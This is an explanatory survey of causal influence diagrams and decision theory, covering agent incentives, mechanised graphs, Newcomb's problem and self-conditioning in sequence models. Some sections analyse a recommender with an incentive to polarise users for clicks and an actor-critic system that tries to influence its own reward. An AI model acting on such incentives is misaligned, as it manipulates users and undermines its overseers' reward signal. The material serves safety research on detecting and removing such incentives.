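information arcs from gender and high school to the predicted grade, and a value arc from the predicted grade to accuracy.

Both information arcs are correct, since the model receives both facts, but only one fact is useful. An observation is material if deleting its arc would lower the highest achievable expected utility. Lauritzen and Nilsson's d-separation test, which treats the decision and its other parents as known, can show from the graph alone that an observation is nonrequisite and therefore immaterial. An observation that the test does not rule out is requisite.

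Two trails connect gender to accuracy. The direct one, through the predicted grade, is blocked because the test treats the prediction as known. The other runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school, and then through education and the actual grade to accuracy. Two arrowheads meet at the predicted grade, so knowing it opens the trail there, but the high school is also known and blocks the trail. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. The high school is requisite because the trail from it through education and the actual grade to accuracy contains no known variable.

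Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, no test using only the graph could rule out more observations, because any requisite observation is material under some choice of functions and probabilities for that graph. The proof needs more than d-separation, because an open trail shows that utility can depend on the observation, but an observation can change how well the agent expects to do without changing its best option. The proof therefore constructs a case in which the best option changes.

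Some invented numbers show the difference between seeing and using. Suppose half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Strong schools take 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the rest attend weak schools. A student gets a good grade with probability 0.7 after a strong school and 0.4 after a weak one. The model gets a utility of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and we can calculate the best policy for each set of observations:

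| Model sees | Accuracy | Group A predicted good | Group B predicted good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and school | 0.65 | 80% | 20% |
| Gender, school and race | 0.65 | 80% | 20% |
| Gender only | 0.55 | 100% | 100% |
| Gender and race | 0.59 | 100% | 0% |

The school is worth 0.10 to a model that otherwise observes only gender. The test also applies to a variable that the model does not yet observe, provided the variable is not downstream of the decision. One adds an information arc from the variable to the decision and checks whether the arc is requisite. Race has no value of information while the model observes the school, because the school blocks the trail from race to the grade. If the designers withhold the school, race becomes worth 0.04.

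### What the decision responds to

Value of information does not capture the problem in the first row of the table. The model does not have race as an input and would do no better with it, yet it predicts a good grade for four times as many students in group A as in group B. Everitt and colleagues define a response incentive to describe this. A policy responds to a variable X if, for some values of the error terms, an intervention on X would change the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

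The graph allows a response incentive on X if a directed path from X to the decision remains after all nonrequisite information arcs are deleted. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on race. Gender's only arc is deleted, so there can be no response incentive on gender. A model could still respond to gender without losing accuracy, for example by using it to break ties between equally good predictions. The definition excludes such cases by requiring every optimal policy to respond.

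The result bears on counterfactual fairness, a standard under which changing a person's sensitive attribute must not change the probability of any decision about them. The numbers in the example imply that at least three quarters of the group B students who attended weak schools would have attended a strong school, and received a better prediction, if they had belonged to group A. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when it has a response incentive. Their result assumes that one can meaningfully intervene on race, which is as open to dispute as the similar claims about gender and obesity discussed earlier.

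The suggested remedy is to withhold the high school from the model. The model then predicts a good grade for everybody, which removes the response to race and lowers accuracy from 0.65 to 0.55. But the remedy is fragile, because race now has value of information and an accurate model would use any other input that was correlated with race. In other settings designers want a response incentive, for instance to make a system react to its shutdown button.

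A path in the graph shows only that a response incentive is possible. If students from weak schools got good grades with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the best policy would be to predict a good grade for everyone, and the model would respond to neither school nor race.

### Control of a user's opinions

The second example is a system that chooses posts for a user and receives utility for clicks. The system sees a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both the posts and those opinions affect clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user, but they do not want the system to polarise the user to make clicks more predictable.

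Under an older concept, a variable has value of control if the agent would gain by being able to set it. Every variable in this diagram except the decision can have value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the posts come too late to affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would likewise gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Predicting behaviour therefore requires knowing which useful variables the decision can influence.

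An instrumental control incentive combines the two requirements. Let X_d be the value X would have if the agent chose d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X took that value while the decision otherwise had its usual effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

Suppose that a political post leaves the user with strong opinions with probability 0.6, and an apolitical post does so with probability 0.1. Users with strong opinions click on political posts with probability 0.5, other users click on them with probability 0.2, and all users click on apolitical posts with probability 0.3.

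| Post shown | Opinions formed as if the post were | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Political | 0.38 |
| Political | Apolitical | 0.23 |
| Apolitical | Political | 0.30 |
| Apolitical | Apolitical | 0.30 |

The optimal policy is to show political posts, since 0.38 is more than 0.30. If the posts stayed political but the user's opinions developed as they would after an apolitical post, the probability of a click would fall to 0.23. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Political posts are optimal here only because of their effect on opinions.

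The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision through X to a value node. Influenced opinions meet it through the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. No such path passes through the original opinions, because no arc leads from the posts to them.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The influenced opinions then have no path to utility, so the incentive to control them disappears. If 10% of users start with strong opinions, the predicted click rate is 0.23 for political posts and 0.30 for apolitical ones, so the system shows apolitical posts.

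This removes a reason to change the user's opinions, but they may still change because the posts affect them. Instrumental control incentives do not cover such side effects. A 2025 revision of Carey and colleagues' paper adds "impact incentives", which cover the variables an agent will affect, intentionally or not.

### Which results need a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues state in a footnote that their results on materiality and value of information do not require a causal diagram. Those results compare the best expected utility with and without an information arc, so the diagram only has to give the right probabilities for each policy. The results on response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives do require a causal diagram.

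In the grade example, reversing the arc from race to high school leaves every probability in the table unchanged, and the school remains the only useful observation. But the reversed graph has no directed path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive seems to disappear.

An arc near the value node can matter in the same way. Suppose the posts completely determined the user's opinions. One could then omit the arc from opinions to clicks and let the arc from posts to clicks represent the whole effect. The probabilities would be the same under every policy, but the new graph would show no incentive to control opinions. Everitt and colleagues give abstract examples of both kinds in an appendix, and note that the misleading diagrams still count as causal in Heckerman and Shachter's weaker sense.

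The criteria are also limited to a single decision, which is enough for a classifier or for choosing one policy at the start of a longer task. They describe optimal policies, but a trained system may miss a manipulation that would serve its objective or acquire habits that its objective does not reward. They cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

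Above all, the modeller has to draw the right graph. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is easier for artificial agents than for most subjects, because many of the arcs follow from the designers' choices about inputs and objectives. Those choices help identify the arcs into the decision and into utility, but the effect of posts on a user's opinions is still an empirical question.

### A node for every mechanism

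*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses mechanised diagrams to show why an agent has the policy it has, which an ordinary influence diagram does not. Every original node gets an extra parent, called a mechanism node, that represents how the original node's value is determined. The mechanism for a chance or value node is its probability table, and the mechanism for a decision is the agent's rule for choosing. Arcs from other mechanism nodes to the decision's mechanism show what that rule depends on.

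There are therefore two ways to influence a decision. In the grade example, changing one applicant's school changes that applicant's prediction through the information arc. Changing how schools affect grades, and then retraining the model, changes the rule the model applies to everyone.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a worker who may go to university before applying for a job. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Going to university lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2, and getting a job raises either's by 5. The firm's hiring system gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. Its only information is whether the worker went to university. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its rule alone, every worker goes to university and the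 system hires only graduates.

Now suppose a lottery sends workers to university with probability one half. If the firm doesn't know this, its system keeps rejecting everyone without a degree. Graduates get 5 minus an average cost of 1.5 and the others get nothing, so the average across all workers is 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery before it chooses a hiring rule, it knows that a degree is no longer informative. On average, it gains 0.5 by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everybody, and the workers' average rises to 4.25.

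Hammond and colleagues call the secret lottery a post-policy intervention and the announced one a pre-policy intervention. The truncated factorisation works for the secret lottery, because only the worker's probability table changes, but not for the announced one, because the firm's rule changes too. Standard causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another, and agents who adapt to their circumstances violate that assumption.

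*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) adapts these models to artificial agents. Hammond and colleagues let several rules count as rational responses to the same circumstances, whereas the newer version uses a function that gives only one. It also restricts rules to families with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks.

### Telling a decision from a chance variable

So far the modeller has declared which nodes are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test based on the idea that agents would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

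Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because the floor is icy, it ends up on the chosen side only with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.30 if it chooses left.

Suppose an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The mouse should switch to going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice now carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose three times in four. So the mouse's rule depends on the mechanisms for the cheese and for the ice. If the experimenter moves the cheese in only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning, it has no chance to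 adapt.

A variable's mechanism might respond to another mechanism for reasons unrelated to the variable's consequences, so adapting is not enough to make the variable a decision. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which the experimenter cuts the variable off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, and the mouse can learn this, it has no reason to keep adjusting its choice to the location of the cheese. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to the mechanism of something the agent values, and stops responding once the variable has no effects.

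A similar step identifies what the agent values. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to getting the cheese.

Whether something counts as an agent on this definition depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will behave as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together do count as one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. The predictor in the grade example can therefore keep responding to race after training ends, but it does so because of how it was trained.

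### Errors that the mechanism nodes reveal

Kenton and colleagues use mechanised diagrams to criticise the proposed fix for the content recommender, which rewards predicted clicks. The ordinary diagram does not show how the designers obtained the predictions. If they trained the click model on past users whose opinions the posts had already changed, it would predict 0.38 for political posts in the example above, and the system would still show them. If users then became harder to influence, a retrained model would give a lower prediction, and the system might switch to apolitical posts. The system's rule therefore adapts to how posts change opinions, even though the ordinary diagram has no path from influenced opinions to utility.

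Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must be about the original user, and suggested training the model on posts offered individually. The criticism is that the same graph fits both the safe and unsafe versions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical criteria only if no mechanism other than a decision's depends on another mechanism.

Kenton and colleagues also correct an earlier diagram, by Langlois and Everitt, of an agent whose actions a human can override. That diagram had an information arc from the override scheme to the agent's policy, which a reader could take to mean that the agent sees whether a particular action will be overridden. Kenton and colleagues instead draw an arc between mechanism nodes. The agent can learn how often overrides happen and choose its policy accordingly, but it does not observe the override before acting.

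A third error is to miscount the agents. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates the reward from each action and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. The researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of this system, with the critic as the only agent, shows no incentive to influence the reward. Yet the system as a whole does try to influence it. Under the adaptation test, the actor's choice and the critic's estimate are both decisions, with different utilities, so criteria for a single agent do not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentive.

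The test relies on strong assumptions. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram if agents always respond optimally, break ties consistently and can learn about every change the experimenter makes. Each agent's decisions and utilities must also form a separate connected group. When a human and a robot share a utility, the test wrongly identifies them as one agent.

The classification also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the cheese were missing from the mouse's diagram, the test would label the mouse's position as what the mouse values. If a decision were missing, the test would label its children as decisions instead. The experiments can therefore correct the types of nodes in a diagram, but the modeller still has to choose the nodes.

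## Whether arcs into a decision are causal

Everitt and colleagues treat arcs into decisions as causal, whereas Heckerman and Shachter treat a decision maker's own choices as uncaused. Both views can be right about the same agent at different times. While the agent in the umbrella problem is still choosing a policy, the arc from the forecast to the decision means only that the policy may depend on the forecast. Once the agent has a policy, an observer can treat that policy as another mechanism and use the forecast to predict whether the agent will take the umbrella.

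People switch between these standpoints easily. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Why did they do that?*, illustrate this with the story of Eve. Before she eats the fruit, she has alternatives, beliefs about whether God will find out, and preferences about what might follow. Afterwards she tells God that the serpent tempted her. She now treats the serpent's words as a cause of her choice, because they made discovery seem less likely and the fruit more attractive.

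The two standpoints give the same advice in an ordinary influence diagram. The agent observes every parent of its decision, and once it knows their values, its choice carries no further information about anything the choice doesn't affect. So

P(outcome | d, observations) = P(outcome | do(d), observations)

for any option d that the policy sometimes selects. After a wet forecast, the probability of rain is 0.774 whether the agent picks up the umbrella or somebody thrusts it into the agent's hand.

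The equation can fail if something the agent does not observe affects the choice, and an influence diagram cannot show such a cause.

### Probabilities for one's own options

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defends the chooser's standpoint with the principle that an adequate model of a decision must not contain the decision maker's own probabilities for the available acts. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, concludes that nothing in the diagram can cause those acts. A variable with parents needs a probability for each of its values given the values of its parents, so acts without probabilities cannot have parents.

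One of Spohn's arguments for the principle is that an agent's probabilities for their own choices don't affect what they decide. The expected utility of an option depends on how likely each outcome is given that option, and the agent picks the best option however likely they were to pick it. So no one could infer these probabilities from the agent's choices or preferences.

Another argument is that a bet on a person's own decision shows only what they want, not what they expect to do. The stake someone will risk on a coin toss shows how likely they think heads is. But suppose a person prefers staying in to going out by a margin worth 5 euros, and someone offers them a bet that pays 10 euros if they go out. They should accept and go out, whether the stake is 1 euro or 100, because they can make sure of winning. If the bet pays only 3 euros, they should refuse it at any stake.

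People do talk as if their acts had probabilities. Spohn's example is someone who thinks it very unlikely that they will wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this as a prediction about circumstances. The person doubts that it will be warm enough, or that anybody will offer them 1,000 marks to do it. Once they have to decide whether to wear the shorts, the remark is no longer appropriate.

The principle also applies to anything the act affects. In an earlier example, a patient recovers with probability 0.8 if treated and 0.5 if not. A patient who also assigns recovery an overall probability of 0.65 has implicitly assigned treatment a probability of (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5.

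The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wlodek Rabinowicz, who found the case for it unconvincing, distinguished two versions. In the weak version, a deliberating agent gives no option a probability of zero or one; in the strong version, the agent gives the options no probabilities at all. Levi's reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, upholds the slogan but rejects the weak version.

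The view is appealing partly because predicting one's own choice can look like an evasion. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who comes into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only making a prediction, as anyone who knows him would. He is speculating about something that is his to decide. Still, the fault may be that he predicts instead of deciding. If he made the same prediction and then gave the money to his sister for safekeeping, he would be using the prediction well.

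Hájek rejects the main arguments for the thesis, including the one from betting, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) agrees that some of those arguments are faulty but argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view. The betting argument does not seem to establish the thesis. A thermometer that heats whatever it touches cannot measure the temperature of a drop of water, but the drop still has a temperature. Similarly, an agent does not need a probability for an option, but that does not make it irrational to have one.

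Spohn himself later softened the principle. People have more evidence about their own habits than anyone else does, and can predict, for example, that they will brush their teeth tonight. Anyone who adopts a strategy for later choices also accepts probabilities for those choices. Spohn's 2012 paper keeps the ban only for the act the agent is now deciding on, and only in the part of the model that determines the best act.

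This dispute matters less for arcs than it might seem, because an agent could believe that habit will cause a choice, give that choice a probability of 0.9, and still compare the options without using that probability. It is harder to say whether the causes of a choice should affect what the agent expects from each option.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, isolates that question. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque one containing either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

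| Choice | If the prediction was one box | If the prediction was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An influence diagram of the problem has a decision node, a chance node for the prediction, and value arcs from both. The agent does not see the prediction, so no information arc runs from it to the decision. The choice comes too late to affect the prediction, so no causal arc runs the other way. The diagram therefore makes the prediction independent of the choice, which is hard to reconcile with the predictor's record.

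A common cause would explain the predictor's record. Perhaps the agent has a disposition that the predictor detected and that also leads to the choice. A causal network would show this as choice ← disposition → prediction, the same structure as smoking ← gene → cancer. The influence diagram cannot include the arc from disposition to choice, because the agent does not observe the disposition.

An evidential decision theorist conditions on the choice as on any other fact. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the expected winnings are

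one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000,

two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Conditioning favours one box even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half of the time; the threshold is 50.05%.

A causal decision theorist intervenes on the choice, which removes the arc from the disposition to the choice. The probability q of getting the million is then the same for both options. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the agent should take both whatever q is.

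*Decision Making via Graphical Models* traces the conflict to the two standpoints. If the choice lies outside the causal structure, it cannot affect what is in the box, but if it is an effect of the agent's earlier self, which the predictor examined, it is good evidence about what is in the box. Even people who find the causal answer convincing are uncomfortable with it. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* is sympathetic to the idea that it is irrational to act on a strategy one knows to be ineffective, but it does not dismiss the problem as a case in which irrationality happens to be rewarded.

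### Whether a choice is an intervention

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of this debate is misplaced, and that the two sides differ over whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Schwarz explains in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that, on this proposal, everyone can use the same formula for expected utility, and the disagreement is about whether the act counts as an intervention. In *Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision* (2016), Hitchcock extends the idea to stranger cases, such as crystal balls and time travellers.

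The first of Schwarz's three objections is that the agent may be unable to intervene in the technical sense. Suppose the disposition determines the choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because its evidence about the disposition is imperfect. Then nothing could break the link between disposition and choice, but the agent still has a decision to make, as a robot running a fixed program does.

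Random electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles could break the link between the agent's disposition and their choice by making them reach for one box. These fluctuations would count as interventions, but the agent does not control them, so their consequences are a poor guide to what to choose.

The third objection, which Schwarz develops from work by Reuben Stern, is that conditioning on an intervention can still produce a spurious correlation. Suppose an agent is equally unsure between two causal hypotheses. On the first, the agent will intervene with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.9. On the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The intervention and the cancer are independent under each hypothesis, and the overall probability of cancer is 0.5. But conditioning on an intervention raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so the probability of cancer becomes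 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The remedy is to compare the options under each causal hypothesis K separately, and then average using the probabilities that the agent gave the hypotheses before considering any act:

EU(d) = Σ P(K) Σ P(outcome | do(d), K) u(outcome).

Schwarz then points out that do(d) is no longer needed. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is either full or empty, and under either hypothesis taking both boxes yields 1,000 more, whether the agent conditions on the choice or intervenes on it. This resembles Heckerman and Shachter's approach, in which the contents of the box are part of the state of the world and are unresponsive to the choice. The causal recommendation therefore requires only that the agent hold fixed whatever the decision cannot change, even if the decision itself has causes.

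Evidence about the effects of a choice causes a different problem. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows the agent in the umbrella problem arriving home dry. If the agent leaves the umbrella behind, it can be certain that it won't rain, since otherwise it would arrive wet. If it takes the umbrella, the probability of rain stays at 0.3. Arriving dry is a common effect of the umbrella and the weather, so knowing about it makes them dependent even if the choice is an intervention. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern calls evidence about something downstream of a choice "exotic" and shows that treating options as interventions does not guarantee independence when an agent has such evidence. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern responds with a new rule for updating on it. Ordinary influence diagrams avoid the problem because they don't allow the agent to observe anything downstream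 of a decision before making it.

### Separating the decision from the act

Spohn, who had recommended taking both boxes since 1976, changed his mind without giving up causal decision theory. He separates the act of taking a box from the decision to take it, the state of mind that ends in an intention. His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person 10,000 dollars for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery but no lasting harm. A brain scan at midnight checks the intention, and the reward does not depend on whether the person drinks.

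If the person decides only at noon, the scan is already over, so drinking brings only misery. But a decision made before midnight causes both the scan result and the drinking. The money outweighs the misery, so they should decide before midnight to drink, and that decision includes not reconsidering at noon.

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arcs from the decision to both the act and the prediction. With these arcs, an ordinary causal calculation favours taking one box. If the act always follows the decision and the predictor is 99% accurate, deciding to take one box has an expected value of 990,000, compared with 11,000 for deciding to take both.

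He contrasts this with an older diagram by Ellery Eells, in which an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. Agents who know what they have decided learn nothing more about the prediction from their act, so they should take both boxes. The recommendation depends on whether the decision itself or something earlier causes the prediction.

Spohn's diagram also shows why one might be tempted to draw an arc from the act to the earlier prediction. If one removes the decision node, which is the common cause of both, only this arc remains to connect them. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow". With the arc, one can still derive the right advice from the smaller diagram, but it does not represent causation backwards in time.

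The smoking story can take either form. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, Spohn sees no use in abstaining. But if the desire itself caused cancer by a route other than smoking, a rational person would have reason not to want to smoke, and so would not smoke.

Spohn admits that the weak point is timing, because people in Newcomb's problem usually first hear about the boxes after the prediction has been made. He replies that they may already have been committed to taking one box without having thought about it, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. But a commitment that existed before the person had heard of the problem looks more like Eells's unknown factor than like a decision. The toxin puzzle avoids this objection because the scientist asks for the decision in advance.

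### Choosing a rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, treat the agent's decision rule as the common cause. In their mechanised diagram, the rule affects both the act and how the predictor makes predictions. The decision has a probability distribution from the start, so their graphs are not influence diagrams. Conditioning on the act favours taking one box, while intervening on the act favours taking both. Intervening on the rule also favours taking one box, because the rule affects the prediction.

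In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box exactly when it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The diagram now has an information arc from the prediction to the choice. This arc is also causal, because a different prediction could lead the agent to choose differently. Evidential and causal decision theorists both take two boxes here, because once the agent can see the money, the choice is no longer evidence about it. Such agents can expect about 11,000 dollars. An agent committed in advance to taking only the second box whenever it is full can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars. An agent without a prior commitment can get this result only if it evaluates whole decision rules and does not update on what it sees.

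In this variant, MacDermott and colleagues avoid a cycle in the graph by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule rather than on its act. If the predictor forecast the act, an agent could falsify every forecast by taking one box when the million was missing and both when it was there. The graph would contain an arc from the choice to the prediction and an information arc back.

They also consider a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Changing an agent's rule could mean changing what this one copy of the code does, which leaves the other agent unaffected, or changing what the code does wherever it runs, which changes the other agent too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses the second interpretation and treats the output of a decision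 function as a logical fact on which every copy depends.

| What the agent does with the diagram | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on the act | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Intervenes on its own rule only | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on the rule wherever it runs | One box | One box | Cooperate |

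The method in the last row requires finding out what would follow from a change to a logical fact, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this, even in principle.

### How people treat their own choices

The psychologists Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that people treat choosing as an intervention, and so infer nothing about an event's usual causes from having chosen it. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that tested this. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants drew similar conclusions from a choice and from an intervention.

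*Decision Making via Graphical Models* reviews related findings that people who believe one thing causes another expect to achieve nothing by acting on the effect, and that they prefer to act on stronger causes. Their decisions also change with their beliefs about the causal structure, in ways that the observed associations alone cannot explain.

Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, found a similar pattern. They described two effects of a common cause and asked participants to estimate probabilities after a deliberate choice, an intervention or an observation. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, but they did not change when the experimenters varied the base rate, although they should have. In the gene story, the risk of cancer for someone made to smoke is 0.11 if half the population carries the gene, but 0.056 if only a fifth does.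 Participants seemed to understand that a choice cuts the link to its usual causes, but not to work out the resulting probability.

People can also take the wrong standpoint when it suits them. A man worried about his heart might run up the stairs, trying much harder than usual, and feel reassured. He has intervened on his performance but treats it as an observation about his health. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) used a dot-tracking task in four experiments to test whether people deceive themselves in this way when a situation is vague enough to allow both interpretations.

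People infer information arcs when they watch somebody else choose. *Decision Making via Graphical Models* describes a game in which a computer displays five letters and a player must write a sixth that differs from all of them. A cover may hide part of the screen from the player. If the player writes a letter that is already on the screen, an observer can infer that the cover was hiding it. In experiments of this kind by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, participants' inferences about what a player could see closely matched those from influence diagrams.

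These experiments show that the chooser's standpoint is more than a convention among decision theorists. They cannot show which standpoint is correct in Newcomb's problem, because they describe only how people reason.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A machine learning system can also fail to distinguish the two standpoints. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when such a model learns from an expert's actions and then acts in the expert's place.

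In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's behaviour correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks one at random, conditions on its own choice, and assigns probability one to finding the prize, although the correct probability is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because there was an information arc from the location to the choice, but there is no such arc to the model's own choice.

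A second example shows how the error persists when the model gets feedback. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model does not know which arm is best, so each has a probability of 0.2. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall to

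0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.077.

If the model treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the calculation becomes

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.333.

A losing pull has made the model more confident in the arm. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best arm in one run and mostly repeated a bad arm in the other two. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

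The same problem arises in language models because they learn from text whose writers had information that the models lack. A waiter who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has presumably seen the menu. If a model produces the same sentence by chance and then conditions on it, it will continue as though somebody had checked the menu. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has twice corrected it to tacos.

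The error disappears if the model can observe everything that guided the expert, and it is small if the model's other observations reveal nearly as much. Otherwise, one solution is to let the model act during training and have the expert say what they would have done at each point. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's answer a low probability, so it never learns to treat its own action as the expert's. The expert must be available to answer, because recorded demonstrations are not enough in general. They do not show what the expert would have done after the model acted differently. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

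This is a strong reason to treat a model's outputs as interventions, but it does not refute evidential decision theory. The model in the box example uses a probability that holds for the expert's choices but not for its own, only half of which find the prize. In Newcomb's problem, 99% of the people who take one box do find the million. An evidential decision theorist can therefore reject the model's inference as a factual mistake and still accept the inference from taking one box to finding the million.

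### What evidence could settle

If an agent's policy is given, an experimenter can test whether the agent responds to an observation. When the observation is a forecast, for example, the experimenter can broadcast false forecasts and see whether the agent's decisions change. While someone is still choosing the policy, the question has no answer yet, because the answer depends on the policy they choose.

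Newcomb's problem is harder because different experiments give different answers. MacDermott and colleagues describe the data each method needs. If an experimenter watched people choose freely, those who took one box would average 990,000 dollars and those who took two would average 11,000. If the experimenter instead assigned choices at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee, taking two boxes would yield 1,000 dollars more on average. If the experimenter assigned decision rules at random before the prediction, the rule of taking one box would yield more, by the same margin as among people choosing freely.

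Both sides can agree in advance on all three results and still disagree about which experiment resembles the situation of someone standing in front of the boxes. More data about the predictor would not settle this. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask a more tractable version of the question. They start with models that only link actions to probabilities of outcomes, and look for assumptions, especially about symmetry, that would justify treating an action as an intervention. A doctor using past patients' records can check such assumptions against how earlier doctors chose treatments. Applying them to a person facing a predictor first requires deciding whether the choice begins with the act, the decision or the rule behind it.

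## Whether arcs out of decisions and between chance variables must be causal

Whether arcs out of decisions and between chance variables must be causal depends on what the diagram is used for. Choosing among the options already in the diagram requires correct probabilities for each option, and many different graphs can represent those. Adding an option, or working out how much control over a variable would be worth, also requires the arcs between chance variables to be causal.

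### Options already in the diagram

Reversing the arc between the weather and the forecast in the umbrella problem did not change their joint distribution, so the expected utility of every policy stayed the same.

Arcs out of decisions don't always have to match causal effects either. A diagram of a bet on a fair coin needs no arc from the choice of heads or tails to winning, because the probability of winning is the same either way. In the HIV example, reversing an arc added an arc from the choice of test to the infection, which the test cannot affect. Both diagrams still lead to the right choice.

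We don't have the same freedom in choosing the probabilities. As the gene story showed, P(outcome | option) must be the probability that the outcome would follow if the option were chosen. But this requires causal judgments only about the available options.

### A new option: fixing the forecast

Suppose someone can make the forecaster announce "dry" whatever the weather will be, and the agent knows this. If the arc runs from the weather to the forecast, this intervention removes the forecast's probability table and leaves the probability of rain at 0.3. The announcement carries no information, so the agent does best by always taking the umbrella, and expected utility falls from 85.4 to 77, its level without any forecast. An agent who did not know about the intervention would leave the umbrella at home every day and average only 70.

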